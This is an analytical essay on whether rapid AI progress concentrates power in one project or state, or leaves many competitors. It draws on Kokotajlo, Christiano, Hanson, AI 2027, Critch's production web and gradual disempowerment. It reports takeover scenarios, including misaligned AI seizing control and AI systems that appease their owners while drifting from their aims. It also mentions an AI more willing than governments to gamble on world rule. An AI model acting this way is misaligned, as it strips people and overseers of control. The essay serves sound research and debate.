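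Readers objected to the history as well. One argued that a German army sent from 1939 to 1910 would soon have stopped working, because it depended on fuel, steel and trade that the earlier world couldn't supply. Tsarist Russia, for instance, couldn't have provided the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed. The critic replied that the industry of 1910 couldn't have kept the tanks running either, and Kokotajlo conceded that the critic might be right.

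The objection matters for AI because a project with very advanced software would still depend on other people's chips, factories and power stations. Another reader similarly argued that a modern aircraft maker sent back 30 years couldn't produce much without its suppliers. A company with a 30-year lead is therefore much weaker than a country with the same lead.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo decided it contained an important mistake that none of his critics had caught. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of discoveries the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to catch up. Hoarding widens the gap in discoveries, but the time needed to catch up may stay the same because the rival is speeding up too.

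He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows as they gain speed. But if the first car entered the slip road three seconds ahead, it is still only three seconds ahead on the motorway.

Even this assumes that every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public research, that research speeds up its rivals equally. The leader's technological advantage grows slightly, but the time its rivals need to reach its current level shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Grace similarly observed in 2014 that as long as a project gets most of its improvement from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is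 probably improving about as fast.

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and that such leads were reasonably common. He gave up his case that the leader would keep its lead for several years. Slow-moving espionage would help the leader, but he no longer knew whether it would help enough.

He also described cases in which the conclusion might still hold. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A company might also gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns, without fighting it. Christiano, his main critic, still disagreed with him about companies, but had agreed that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time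 as progress accelerated.

One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the number of discoveries, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, the mistake matters much less, because hoarding does increase a project's lead in the number of discoveries.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This could happen even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. If research runs ten times as fast, a three-month lag amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

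Chan and colleagues have a similar worry about institutions. States, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. During an intelligence explosion, a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But Chan and colleagues think the checks may survive if the technology spreads quickly or if AI helps defenders more than attackers.

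### From a better AI to more power

A leader can start by keeping its best system to itself. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, so a developer could automate much of its research before anyone outside knew. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

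The leading project can keep its methods secret and still earn revenue to spend on chips. It can sell access to an AI system without revealing how it built the system, much as Google sells the use of its search engine but not its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies currently fund their budgets largely from investors' expectations rather than from sales. A project that looks likely to win may therefore be able to buy more chips than its rivals, which makes it more likely to win. This can happen even though, on their rough calibration, the feedback from AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without outside inputs.

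A government could remove the financial pressure entirely. In the discussion of his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo imagined a state that taxes an economy booming because of publicly available AI and gives the money to one secret project. That project could use everyone else's discoveries while sharing none of its own. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

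Merging projects would also remove the leader's closest competitors. Suppose the top three companies are in one country and only weeks apart, and the best foreign project is a year behind them. None of the three has much of a lead, but if their government combined them, the merged project would be a year ahead of its nearest competitor.

The remaining step in the argument is from a lead in AI research to economic and military strength. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes how, if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of its economic power, as the size of its workforce is today. On the military side, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a country can make up for falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles with strength elsewhere, but he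 doesn't think any other strength could make up for falling behind in superintelligence.

### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues combined many of these steps in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In it, AI agents can do the engineering side of AI research by January 2027. Hundreds of thousands of copies work at many times the speed of human thought. By June, human researchers have stopped contributing, and by September AI does all the research 50 times as fast as before, making about a year's progress each week.

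The scenario's leading developer is a fictional American company, and its main rival is China, which merges its laboratories into one project and steals an American model. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and misaligned AI systems take control of the world. In the other, the American government gives the leader the data centres of competing companies, and a small committee ends up directing the most powerful AI on Earth.

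In *My takeaways from AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) doesn't expect weaker AI systems to restrain the strongest ones if the transition takes about a year, because the models that anyone can download will be too far behind. He also compares superintelligence with the early atomic bomb. A country that has the weapon, and knows that its rival will have it next year, can use its advantage now or lose it. He suggests that the temptation to act may be greater with superintelligence, because it might allow regime change without bloodshed. The rival can foresee this and may attack the leader's project before it is finished.

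The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since judged that real progress is somewhat slower than the scenario described, and it doesn't regard the scenario's ending as inevitable. In July 2026 it proposed slowing development so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### What the view must assume

All these arguments assume that an AI lead could let one power defeat the rest. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this as an assumption that needs its own defence, even when the leader is a superpower. It is harder to defend if AI progress levels off soon after passing human level, because rivals would then catch up and the leader would have to use its advantage before they did.

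Much of the leader's progress must also come from work that others can't copy. The history of the atomic bomb gives mixed evidence on whether this is possible. Ord (2022) finds that secrecy during the bomb's development sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired, and describes the success of Soviet spying as dramatic. The four-year delay that Kokotajlo describes shows that stolen knowledge took time to use, but much of that time went into building an industry to produce plutonium and uranium. A thief who copies a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it.

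Next, the lead has to last long enough for the leader to turn it into power. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that, after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, a country would need two to five years to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used. This is one commentator's estimate and could easily be wrong, but if it is roughly right, a lead of a few months would not be enough to overcome a nuclear-armed state by force. The leader would have to keep its lead for years or rely on faster methods, such as cyberattacks and persuasion.

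Finally, the leader must be willing to act. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not conquer the Soviet Union. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann argued for a preventive war. It is doubtful that the United States could have won one. A participant in Grace's discussion observed that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Another thought that the American government would have refused even a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed. He added that an AI less averse to risk might accept that gamble.

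## The case that many projects stay competitive

Most technologies have spread long before anyone could use them to rule the world, and many writers expect the same of AI. Kokotajlo, who argued against this view in 2019, summarised the version he had often heard, in which many projects would learn from one another through trade and theft, others would always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions would form to offset the leader's advantage. People give several arguments for this conclusion, and some are stronger than others if the last phase of the takeoff is very fast.

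### Many small improvements

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* gives the example of a tractor, which has thousands of parts, each relying on dozens of technologies. Even a spectacular improvement to one part makes the tractor only slightly better. Most of the small gains that add up to better tractors come from the people who build and use them, and few from research laboratories. An economy has far more parts, so Hanson expects it to improve even more smoothly. He notes that no single technology caused a visible jump in world output between 1950 and 2003.

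If AI improves in the same way, one team will make only a tiny share of the improvements it needs. It will have to get the rest by trade or imitation, and others will get its improvements by the same means. The UberTool company of the 2008 debate would have had to either replace thousands of specialised suppliers or keep buying from them, which would have kept them in business.

Hanson does expect fast growth. He estimates that farming and then industry each made the economy grow 60 to 250 times as fast as before. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time of world output from about 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (He gives a week to a month in his article, which doesn't match his own figures.) But he expects the whole economy to grow at this pace, because machines would be able to replace human labour in every industry at once.

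The spread of farming is an awkward case in Hanson's history, because it shows that a small group that grows faster can outgrow the rest of the world. About 10,000 years ago, a few of the world's 4 million people took up farming. Their numbers doubled every 900 years, while the population of hunters and gatherers had taken about a quarter of a million years to double, and farmers soon made up most of humanity. In Hanson's favour, these farmers lived in many separate communities, their neighbours could copy them, and no single village came to dominate.

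AI research may also differ from tractor-making because the people who build AI are among its heaviest users. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect AI to automate software research first, partly because AI companies can observe their own work and generate the training data themselves. An AI company could therefore gain from its own use of AI much of the learning that Hanson attributes to a whole industry.

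In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that a mind is useful mainly because it holds a large stock of knowledge, and that no single team can produce much of that knowledge. This describes language models well as long as they learn mostly from text that every developer can collect, but less well when they learn from their own attempts at mathematics and programming, which a developer can keep private.

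### Rivals who are nearly as good

Christiano expects the leading project to have rivals that are almost as capable, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make. Before anyone built an AI that could take over the world, someone would therefore have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already bring almost as much growth and military power, so people would have strong reasons to build and use it widely.

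According to Issawiki, even Christiano would expect a sudden unipolar outcome if somebody dropped an AI capable of rapid self-improvement into today's world, because nothing could match it. In the world Christiano expects, however, the runners-up have AI that is almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back with some success. They also soon reach the level the leader has now, although the leader will have moved on by then.

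Drexler similarly finds it extremely implausible that people would face very advanced AI without first having weaker AI that an ingenious and well-funded group could use to decisive effect. This doesn't straightforwardly favour a balance of power, however, because some group might use the weaker AI to win before the stronger AI arrives.

Yudkowsky doubts that the period of near-equality would last long enough to matter. Issawiki's *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes his reasoning that a process which feeds on its own output should either die out or explode. For it to speed up gently, each improvement would have to make the next one harder by just the right amount, a narrow range he compares to a keyhole. He made a related point about the board game Go, writing that AI was about as good as the best human players for a week, after being much worse and before becoming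 much better.

While people still do much of the research, progress speeds up gradually whatever the value of r. Yudkowsky's argument that a gradual takeoff must pass through a narrow keyhole applies mainly once AI can do the research without people, when progress should either level off or explode. The example of Go compares AI with people, so it doesn't show that one AI project would pull far ahead of the others. Two developers could pass the human champions within the same week. The example does show how little time there might be to respond.

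Christiano is less certain of a slow takeoff than people who cite him often suggest. In a later discussion he gave about a 30% chance of a takeoff that counts as fast by his own economic test, and a 10 to 20% chance of something like the more extreme takeoff Yudkowsky imagines.

### Selling technology or hoarding it

Near-equals could still fall behind if the leader stopped sharing what it knew. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about this in the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument. Christiano thought hoarding would put the leader at a disadvantage, because companies sell the use of their inventions and spend the money on making more. A leader that refused to sell would therefore end up with fewer inventions than its ordinary competitors. He also thought that a leader whose technology made it much more productive than everyone else could come to dominate the world just by selling products.

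Kokotajlo agreed that this was true in the long run, but thought that investors or a rich parent company could support a secretive project for the few years that matter. He also doubted that any company could achieve world domination by selling products, because governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy its products.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought that in an economy growing as fast as Kokotajlo assumed, at least a tenth of all output would go into AI research. He argued that even Google couldn't match that spending for long without earning money from its AI. For example, a secretive project might have a fixed budget of $10 billion a year, while a rival that sells its AI starts with $5 billion and doubles its budget every year. The rival would catch up after one year and have four times as much to spend after three. Kokotajlo largely conceded the point, accepting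 that the backers who could afford the leading project one year would be much poorer than those who could afford it the next.

Wei Dai also pointed out that a leader can ease this dilemma by selling access to its AI while keeping its methods secret. Rivals can still buy access and use the AI to speed up their own research, unless the leader forbids that use and can enforce the ban.

Christiano also asked how one project could get so much computing power. To have more than all the others combined, it would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and he would call a project that size a coalition of states. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would only need more than any single rival. Christiano answered that if so much depends on scale, investors are making an enormous mistake by not putting far more money into one project, and somebody should explain why they would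 make it.

Another participant pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it has to double about 17 times to match the rest. A project ten times as large would still need about 14 doublings. Kokotajlo's 30-year lead was a guess about great powers, which start only a few doublings short. Kokotajlo objected that income doesn't predict conquest well, because Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. The participant agreed that income and military power can differ, but saw no sign that AI companies had a larger share of the world's military power than of its spending.

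Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about coalitions. Kokotajlo thought a coalition against the leader would struggle to keep its discoveries secret, since one company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy much more easily than the reverse. The leader could then use the coalition's research as well as its own. The coalition Christiano had in mind would look much like the existing world economy, in which firms keep some technology private and charge for its use. A leader that wanted the technology would have to pay for it like everybody else, and would have to sell something to raise the money.

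Kokotajlo also observed that the second- to tenth-strongest states could easily defeat the strongest one together, but rarely try. He expected two or three blocs of almost equal strength, which would be a multipolar outcome with fewer poles than Christiano had in mind. After finding the mistake in his argument, Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected version came close to the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for any one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

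### Progress without a single self-improving AI

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI research can be automated without the self-rewriting AI of the classic single-winner story. Developers can automate it one task at a time, as they do other work. One system might propose designs for new models while others write code, prepare data or test the results. Each provides a service, with a bounded task and limited time and resources, and stops when it has delivered its result. Together these services can build better services, which can then build better ones, but no single system needs a goal beyond its own task. Different companies could supply different services, as they do in other industries.

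It is uncertain how bounded the systems would stay. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Issawiki also quotes, expects the first AI systems that can decisively change the world's course to plan only within certain domains, as a Go program plans moves without knowing about the room it is in. He adds that some domains might be general enough for a misbehaving system to cause large problems. Customers also have a reason to prefer an AI that carries out a whole project unsupervised.

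Ownership is a bigger gap in the argument that many projects will stay competitive. One company could own the entire collection of services, keep the best of them for itself, and improve them faster than anyone else. Under Drexler's model, the winner is less likely to be an AI acting for itself, but a company or state could still win by using AI.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) and argue that intelligence is social by nature. They point out that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system he worked in was more capable than he was.

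Evans and colleagues' evidence from AI concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They found that the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contain something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate on hard problems. Models also developed the pattern when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and even more AI agents, and to grow like a city.

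The evidence supports a claim about how AI systems think, not about who controls them. A debate inside one model takes place on one company's chips. An AI agent that copies itself, gives each copy part of a problem and combines the answers is a society in their sense, but rival companies still face a single competitor. They do want separate AI systems to check one another, such as an AI in a labour ministry that audits a company's hiring software. But they propose this for governments to carry out, and they give no reason to think that rival developers will stay close to the leader.

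### Ability that doesn't bring power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question whether better AI leads to more power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects fast-takeoff scenarios, although they present it as a statement of a worldview and don't try to answer every counterargument. Their central idea, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is to split "intelligence" into *capability*, which is what a system can do, and *power*, which is its ability to change the world around it.

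Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the slow process that leads from an invention to its effects. Researchers invent large language models, a company turns one into a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people adapt how they work and live. Each stage has its own speed limit, and he expects the large effects to take decades.

Slow adoption would weaken a leader even if its lead in the laboratory were real. Suppose the leader's army needs five years to adopt a new AI system, and a rival develops an equivalent system six months after the leader. The rival would then have its system four and a half years before the leader's army is ready, which is plenty of time to prepare.

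But a rapid phase could move faster than this kind of adoption. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes the counter-view that profit and the race between the United States and China will push AI past the usual obstacles. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies. Slow adoption could even favour the leader, because a developer can use its own AI for research immediately, while hospitals, banks and armies take years to adopt it. In that time, the developer might build systems that can act through the internet without any institution adopting them.

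Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the normal-technology thesis holds even if AI systems improve themselves, because benefits and risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it. They add that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. This argument is strong where a leading project needs other people's cooperation, for example to run a hospital or collect taxes. It is weaker for AI research and cyberattacks, because a developer that uses its AI internally has already deployed it, and outsiders may not know.

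Their argument also doesn't imply that there will be many developers. On their view, a single company could own the only advanced AI and still have little power over anyone for years.

### How chips and factories would spread power

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill link the number of powerful parties to the type of feedback that drives the acceleration. If better software is enough to sustain it, a developer with plenty of chips can continue largely alone. If progress also needs better chips, or many more of them, it has to involve the people who design and make chips.

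| Type of intelligence explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay | Who would have power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms and data | About three months to train a new model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| AI-technology | The above, and research on chips | Many months to make a new stock of chips | The same owners, and indirectly chip-industry firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
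| Full-stack | The above, and the physical work of making chips | Years to build factories | All of these, and much of the industrial base, including in China and the Gulf states |

If the feedback loop includes chip research and chip production as well as software, more people can slow the leader down by withholding something it needs. A wider loop is also more likely to sustain an acceleration. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the chance that progress would keep speeding up at about 50% if the loop includes only software, 75% if it also includes chip research, and 90% if AI also makes the chips.

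The order in which the loops start is less favourable to the followers. Software comes first and has the shortest delays, so the leader may gain most of its advantage before it needs anyone's factories. The size of that advantage depends on when the software loop fades. Davidson and colleagues measure progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software, and estimate that a thousandfold increase yields roughly one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In their "bumpy" scenario, the software explosion fades after about one such jump, and progress then continues more slowly through chips and factories. In their "rapid" scenario, it yields two or more jumps within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips.

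A balance of power is hardest to maintain in the rapid scenario. Davidson and colleagues accept that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country, or even one company. The resulting leader might find ways to replace or pressure its suppliers. The suppliers have some protection because a better factory design still has to be built, and they own the factories that exist in the meantime.

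Participation could widen and still be unequal. Davidson and colleagues think a full-stack explosion might favour authoritarian states, which can build quickly under permissive rules and may save a larger share of their income. Control could then shift from AI companies to a few large industrial states.

### Conditions for a lasting balance

Several projects can stay competitive only if the followers are close behind the leader when the fastest phase begins, and closer than they needed to be during the run-up. The followers also need their own chips and money. Trade spreads technology only while the leader is willing to sell, and a project that expects to win may decide that its best system is more valuable if it keeps it for its own use.

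A coalition has to notice the danger before it can respond, and noticing it is harder when companies use new systems internally before releasing them. For many projects to stay competitive, governments must also not merge the leading ones.

Even if all this holds, there might be fewer independent powers than there seem to be. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AI systems. He counted these as about ten minds that would decide almost everything. The companies could be evenly matched, and trade with one another as Hanson expects, while those ten minds made most of the decisions for all of them.

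## The case that many competitors are bad for human values

A balance of power between AI projects may stop any one of them from ruling the rest, but it doesn't protect everyone else from the effects of their competition. Several writers argue that competition could push people aside even if no project dominates and every AI system does what its owner asks, because owners who kept people in charge would fall behind owners who didn't.

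### Workers that can be copied

Bostrom gave the economic version of this argument in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. He assumed that cheap machines that can replace people would arrive quickly, and that governments would regulate them lightly but protect property strongly. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the chapter for Grace's reading group, lists the consequences he expected.

Wages would fall first. Machines have so far mostly made workers more productive, much as ploughs and carriages made horses more useful. Cars and tractors then replaced the horses. Once a machine can do a whole job, no employer has to pay a person more than the machine costs to run. If a digital worker brings in $10 an hour and costs $1 to run, its owner makes $9 an hour from each copy, so he runs more. His competitors do the same, until the extra labour pushes the price of the work down to about $1 an hour,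 which is too little for a person who needs $5 an hour for food and rent.

More labour doesn't lower wages if everything workers need for the job increases too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* therefore bases its version of the argument on essential inputs that are scarce and hard to increase quickly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in all work.) For example, a farm economy might have a fixed amount of land and output that rises with the square root of the number of workers. A hundred times as many workers would then produce only ten times as much, and the value of one more worker's labour would fall to a tenth of what it was.

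The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the reading group quotes as a dissenter, expects smart machines to keep complementing people. He thinks a doctor's job will survive because much of it consists of being a friend, persuader and motivational coach. People who work well with machines would become very rich and employ others in personal services. This could support wages as long as customers prefer humans in such jobs, even when machines can do them.

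If wages collapse, all income goes to the owners of AI systems and other capital. That income would be so large that a small fraction of it could keep everyone else comfortable. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. One proposal is for the government to buy each citizen a portfolio of shares when they turn 18, which they couldn't sell straight away. Poverty is therefore avoidable in Bostrom's scenario if those who control the wealth agree to share it or are already obliged to.

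Population growth could use up even a generous fund, because a digital mind can reproduce as fast as a computer can copy it. Suppose 100 digital minds share a fixed income equally with each other and any newcomers. If 99 of them never copy themselves and one doubles its numbers every year, its copies outnumber the others after seven years, and after 20 years each mind's share is about 1/10,000 of what it was. A participant in the reading group pointed out that settling space would only delay this, since the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. One solution in the reading group's summary is to make parents provide for each copy from their own resources. But a country that adopted this rule could face rivals that copied workers without limit.

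Competition would also affect what kinds of mind become common. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that selection among emulations (software copies of human brains) would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, a copy that accepts deletion as soon as it finishes a task costs less than one that insists on a long life. Shulman thinks such groups could override human values, though their internal discipline could also make global coordination easier.

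Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that evolutionary pressure always leads somewhere desirable. In *Superintelligence* he considered an extreme case in which the most efficient workers aren't conscious, so a highly advanced economy has nobody in it to enjoy the results.

### The production web

Bostrom's argument explains how workers could lose their income, but it leaves the owners of AI rich and presumably in control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how the owners might lose control too. In his scenario, competing companies use a new algorithm that combines language and planning to make software that advises managers. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, including some conflict resolution among staff. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so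 the software spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, property and utilities, together with robotic factories, can supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls this network the *production web*. One of its members adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, with generous redundancy pay.

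To everyone else this looks like prosperity, because the web sells excellent goods at very low prices. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Courts can't easily find any harm, since competition law is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the web to survive and can't shut it down. It then gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

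Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a fast version, automated trading organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories in the second year.

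All these versions end the same way because each has the same competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls such a pressure a *robust agent-agnostic process*. "Robust" means that the process continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" means that it doesn't matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can take the lead. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one member to stay behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, commented (as tkgilbert) that whether a market has monopolies, unions or regulators under industry's influence may explain more than anything a particular firm does.

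On this account, shutting down or correcting one company in the web would accomplish little, since another would take its place. Critch wants AI systems that care about human survival, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies and states better ways to cooperate. He concedes that nobody has worked out what level is tolerable.

Critch's scenarios assume that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. One reader objected that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated firms. This would slow the process and leave more time to respond, although firms that resisted would still face pressure to become more efficient.

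### Whether aligned systems would let it happen

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the discussion below the essay. He argued that competition forces companies to produce and invest efficiently but doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. People already compete and trade, and most of what they make eventually becomes something somebody wants. He asked why this should change if aligned AI systems did the trading. An aligned AI chief executive would warn its board about where things were heading and ask people to help prevent it. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for its shareholders as to secure electricity for its factories. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, likewise thought that the systems in the story weren't aligned with their owners.

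Critch answered by describing how a board might give up control step by step. At first the automated chief executive meets its directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards stop giving up control this way, but they fail to agree to do so.

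Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. If a system preserves 99.99% of what matters at each of a million steps, and the losses multiply, almost nothing is left. This result depends on nobody correcting the errors along the way, but the board's meetings were meant to correct them.

Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owner satisfied from day to day, while drifting away from what the owner really wants, is a central example of misalignment. If "aligned" means reliably pursuing what the principals intend, he is right that Critch's chief executive ends up misaligned. But the directors caused the drift by cancelling the meetings because of pressure from competitors. The disagreement is therefore partly about the remedy. Christiano would build AI systems that stay faithful without constant checking, while Critch would make it possible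 for companies to keep checking without losing out to competitors.

They also disagreed about how much a competitor loses by caring about people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99% of its income, while one participant saves 95% and spends the rest on what it values. He estimated that this participant's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third.) Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost far less than 4% of such an economy.

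Critch accepted that the long-run loss is tiny, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values, one of which has a faction that cares only about efficiency. The faction's companies grow quickly, and the other culture copies them to avoid falling behind. The efficiency-focused factions in the two cultures then want the same thing, so they can cooperate more easily than the cultures themselves. Christiano couldn't see why they would, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose business, however much both cared about production.

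Shulman thought that governments would step in. The United States, its main allies and China produce roughly 40% of the world's output, and AI and computing are even more concentrated. He thought that few enough powers could force a slowdown for them to bargain with one another. Governments have also regulated companies over dangers much smaller than extinction. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that everyone, including themselves, was going to die. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought it unlikely. The situation would be worse if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would keep giving up control until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take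 over the world.

These replies make the production web hard to believe in its original form. For it to happen, either AI systems must fail their owners or people must hear accurate warnings and carry on anyway. People might ignore the warnings, depending on how the danger looks to them. One participant compared the hopeful case to avoiding nuclear war and the pessimistic case to climate policy. Critch's story is closer to the climate case, because for most of it the harm builds up slowly while everybody enjoys the benefits.

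### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without any AI disobeying its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions depend on people's work and thought, so they can't function if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Even the most brutal governments needed people, which left their subjects with some influence and eventually brought down systems that didn't meet basic needs.

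In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses produce for whoever receives it instead. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the shift to reinforce itself, because students and employers will have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people will make AI even more attractive.

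Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while controlling less and less. If the economy grew a hundredfold and consumers' share of spending fell from 70% to 1.4%, they would have twice as much to spend but would direct almost none of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to buy necessities even though the economy looks rich.

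A similar change could happen in politics. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content, but it would have much less reason to give them a say if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead. Machines could also replace soldiers and police officers, some of whom might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Culture has so far depended on people to create it and pass it on, so customs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people as artists and even as companions. Songs, stories and beliefs could then spread without benefiting anyone, and governments might use AI to influence what people think.

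People might try to use one institution to protect their place in another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit to change policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

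*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The assumption matters because people have the most power to resist at the beginning, when workers who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and riot. A financial crash or a serious AI accident could also halt development before they lose that power. However, an interruption in one country would leave its rivals free to continue, and the original incentives would return once development resumed. If the criticism is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but people could still lose power after a pause.

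Christiano's reply to Critch is also weaker here. An honest AI adviser could warn a laid-off worker that people like him are losing influence, but the warning would come too late if he had nothing left to bargain with. An adviser to a government or a large shareholder might have no problem to report, since its client's position would be improving. Alignment in the narrow sense protects people in proportion to what the AI systems working for them can do, so it gives little protection to people with no capital and no useful labour.

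The owners are less clearly at risk. Kulveit and colleagues think owners might lose control too, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee them closely. But that depends on whether the systems would stay faithful without supervision, which Christiano and Critch disagreed about.

### A singleton as the remedy

If competition causes the harm, one remedy is an authority over the competitors. Critch's directors cancelled their meetings because rival companies had cancelled theirs. An authority that required every company to hold the meetings would remove this reason to cancel, because no company would fall behind its rivals by complying.

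Bostrom favours a good singleton for this reason. In *What is a Singleton?* he lists problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war. Another is a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources everybody wants. Hanson's model predicts such a race if there is no singleton. A singleton could also prevent harmful evolution by changing which traits let a population grow. For digital minds, this could mean limiting copying or directing resources to minds that enjoy their lives.

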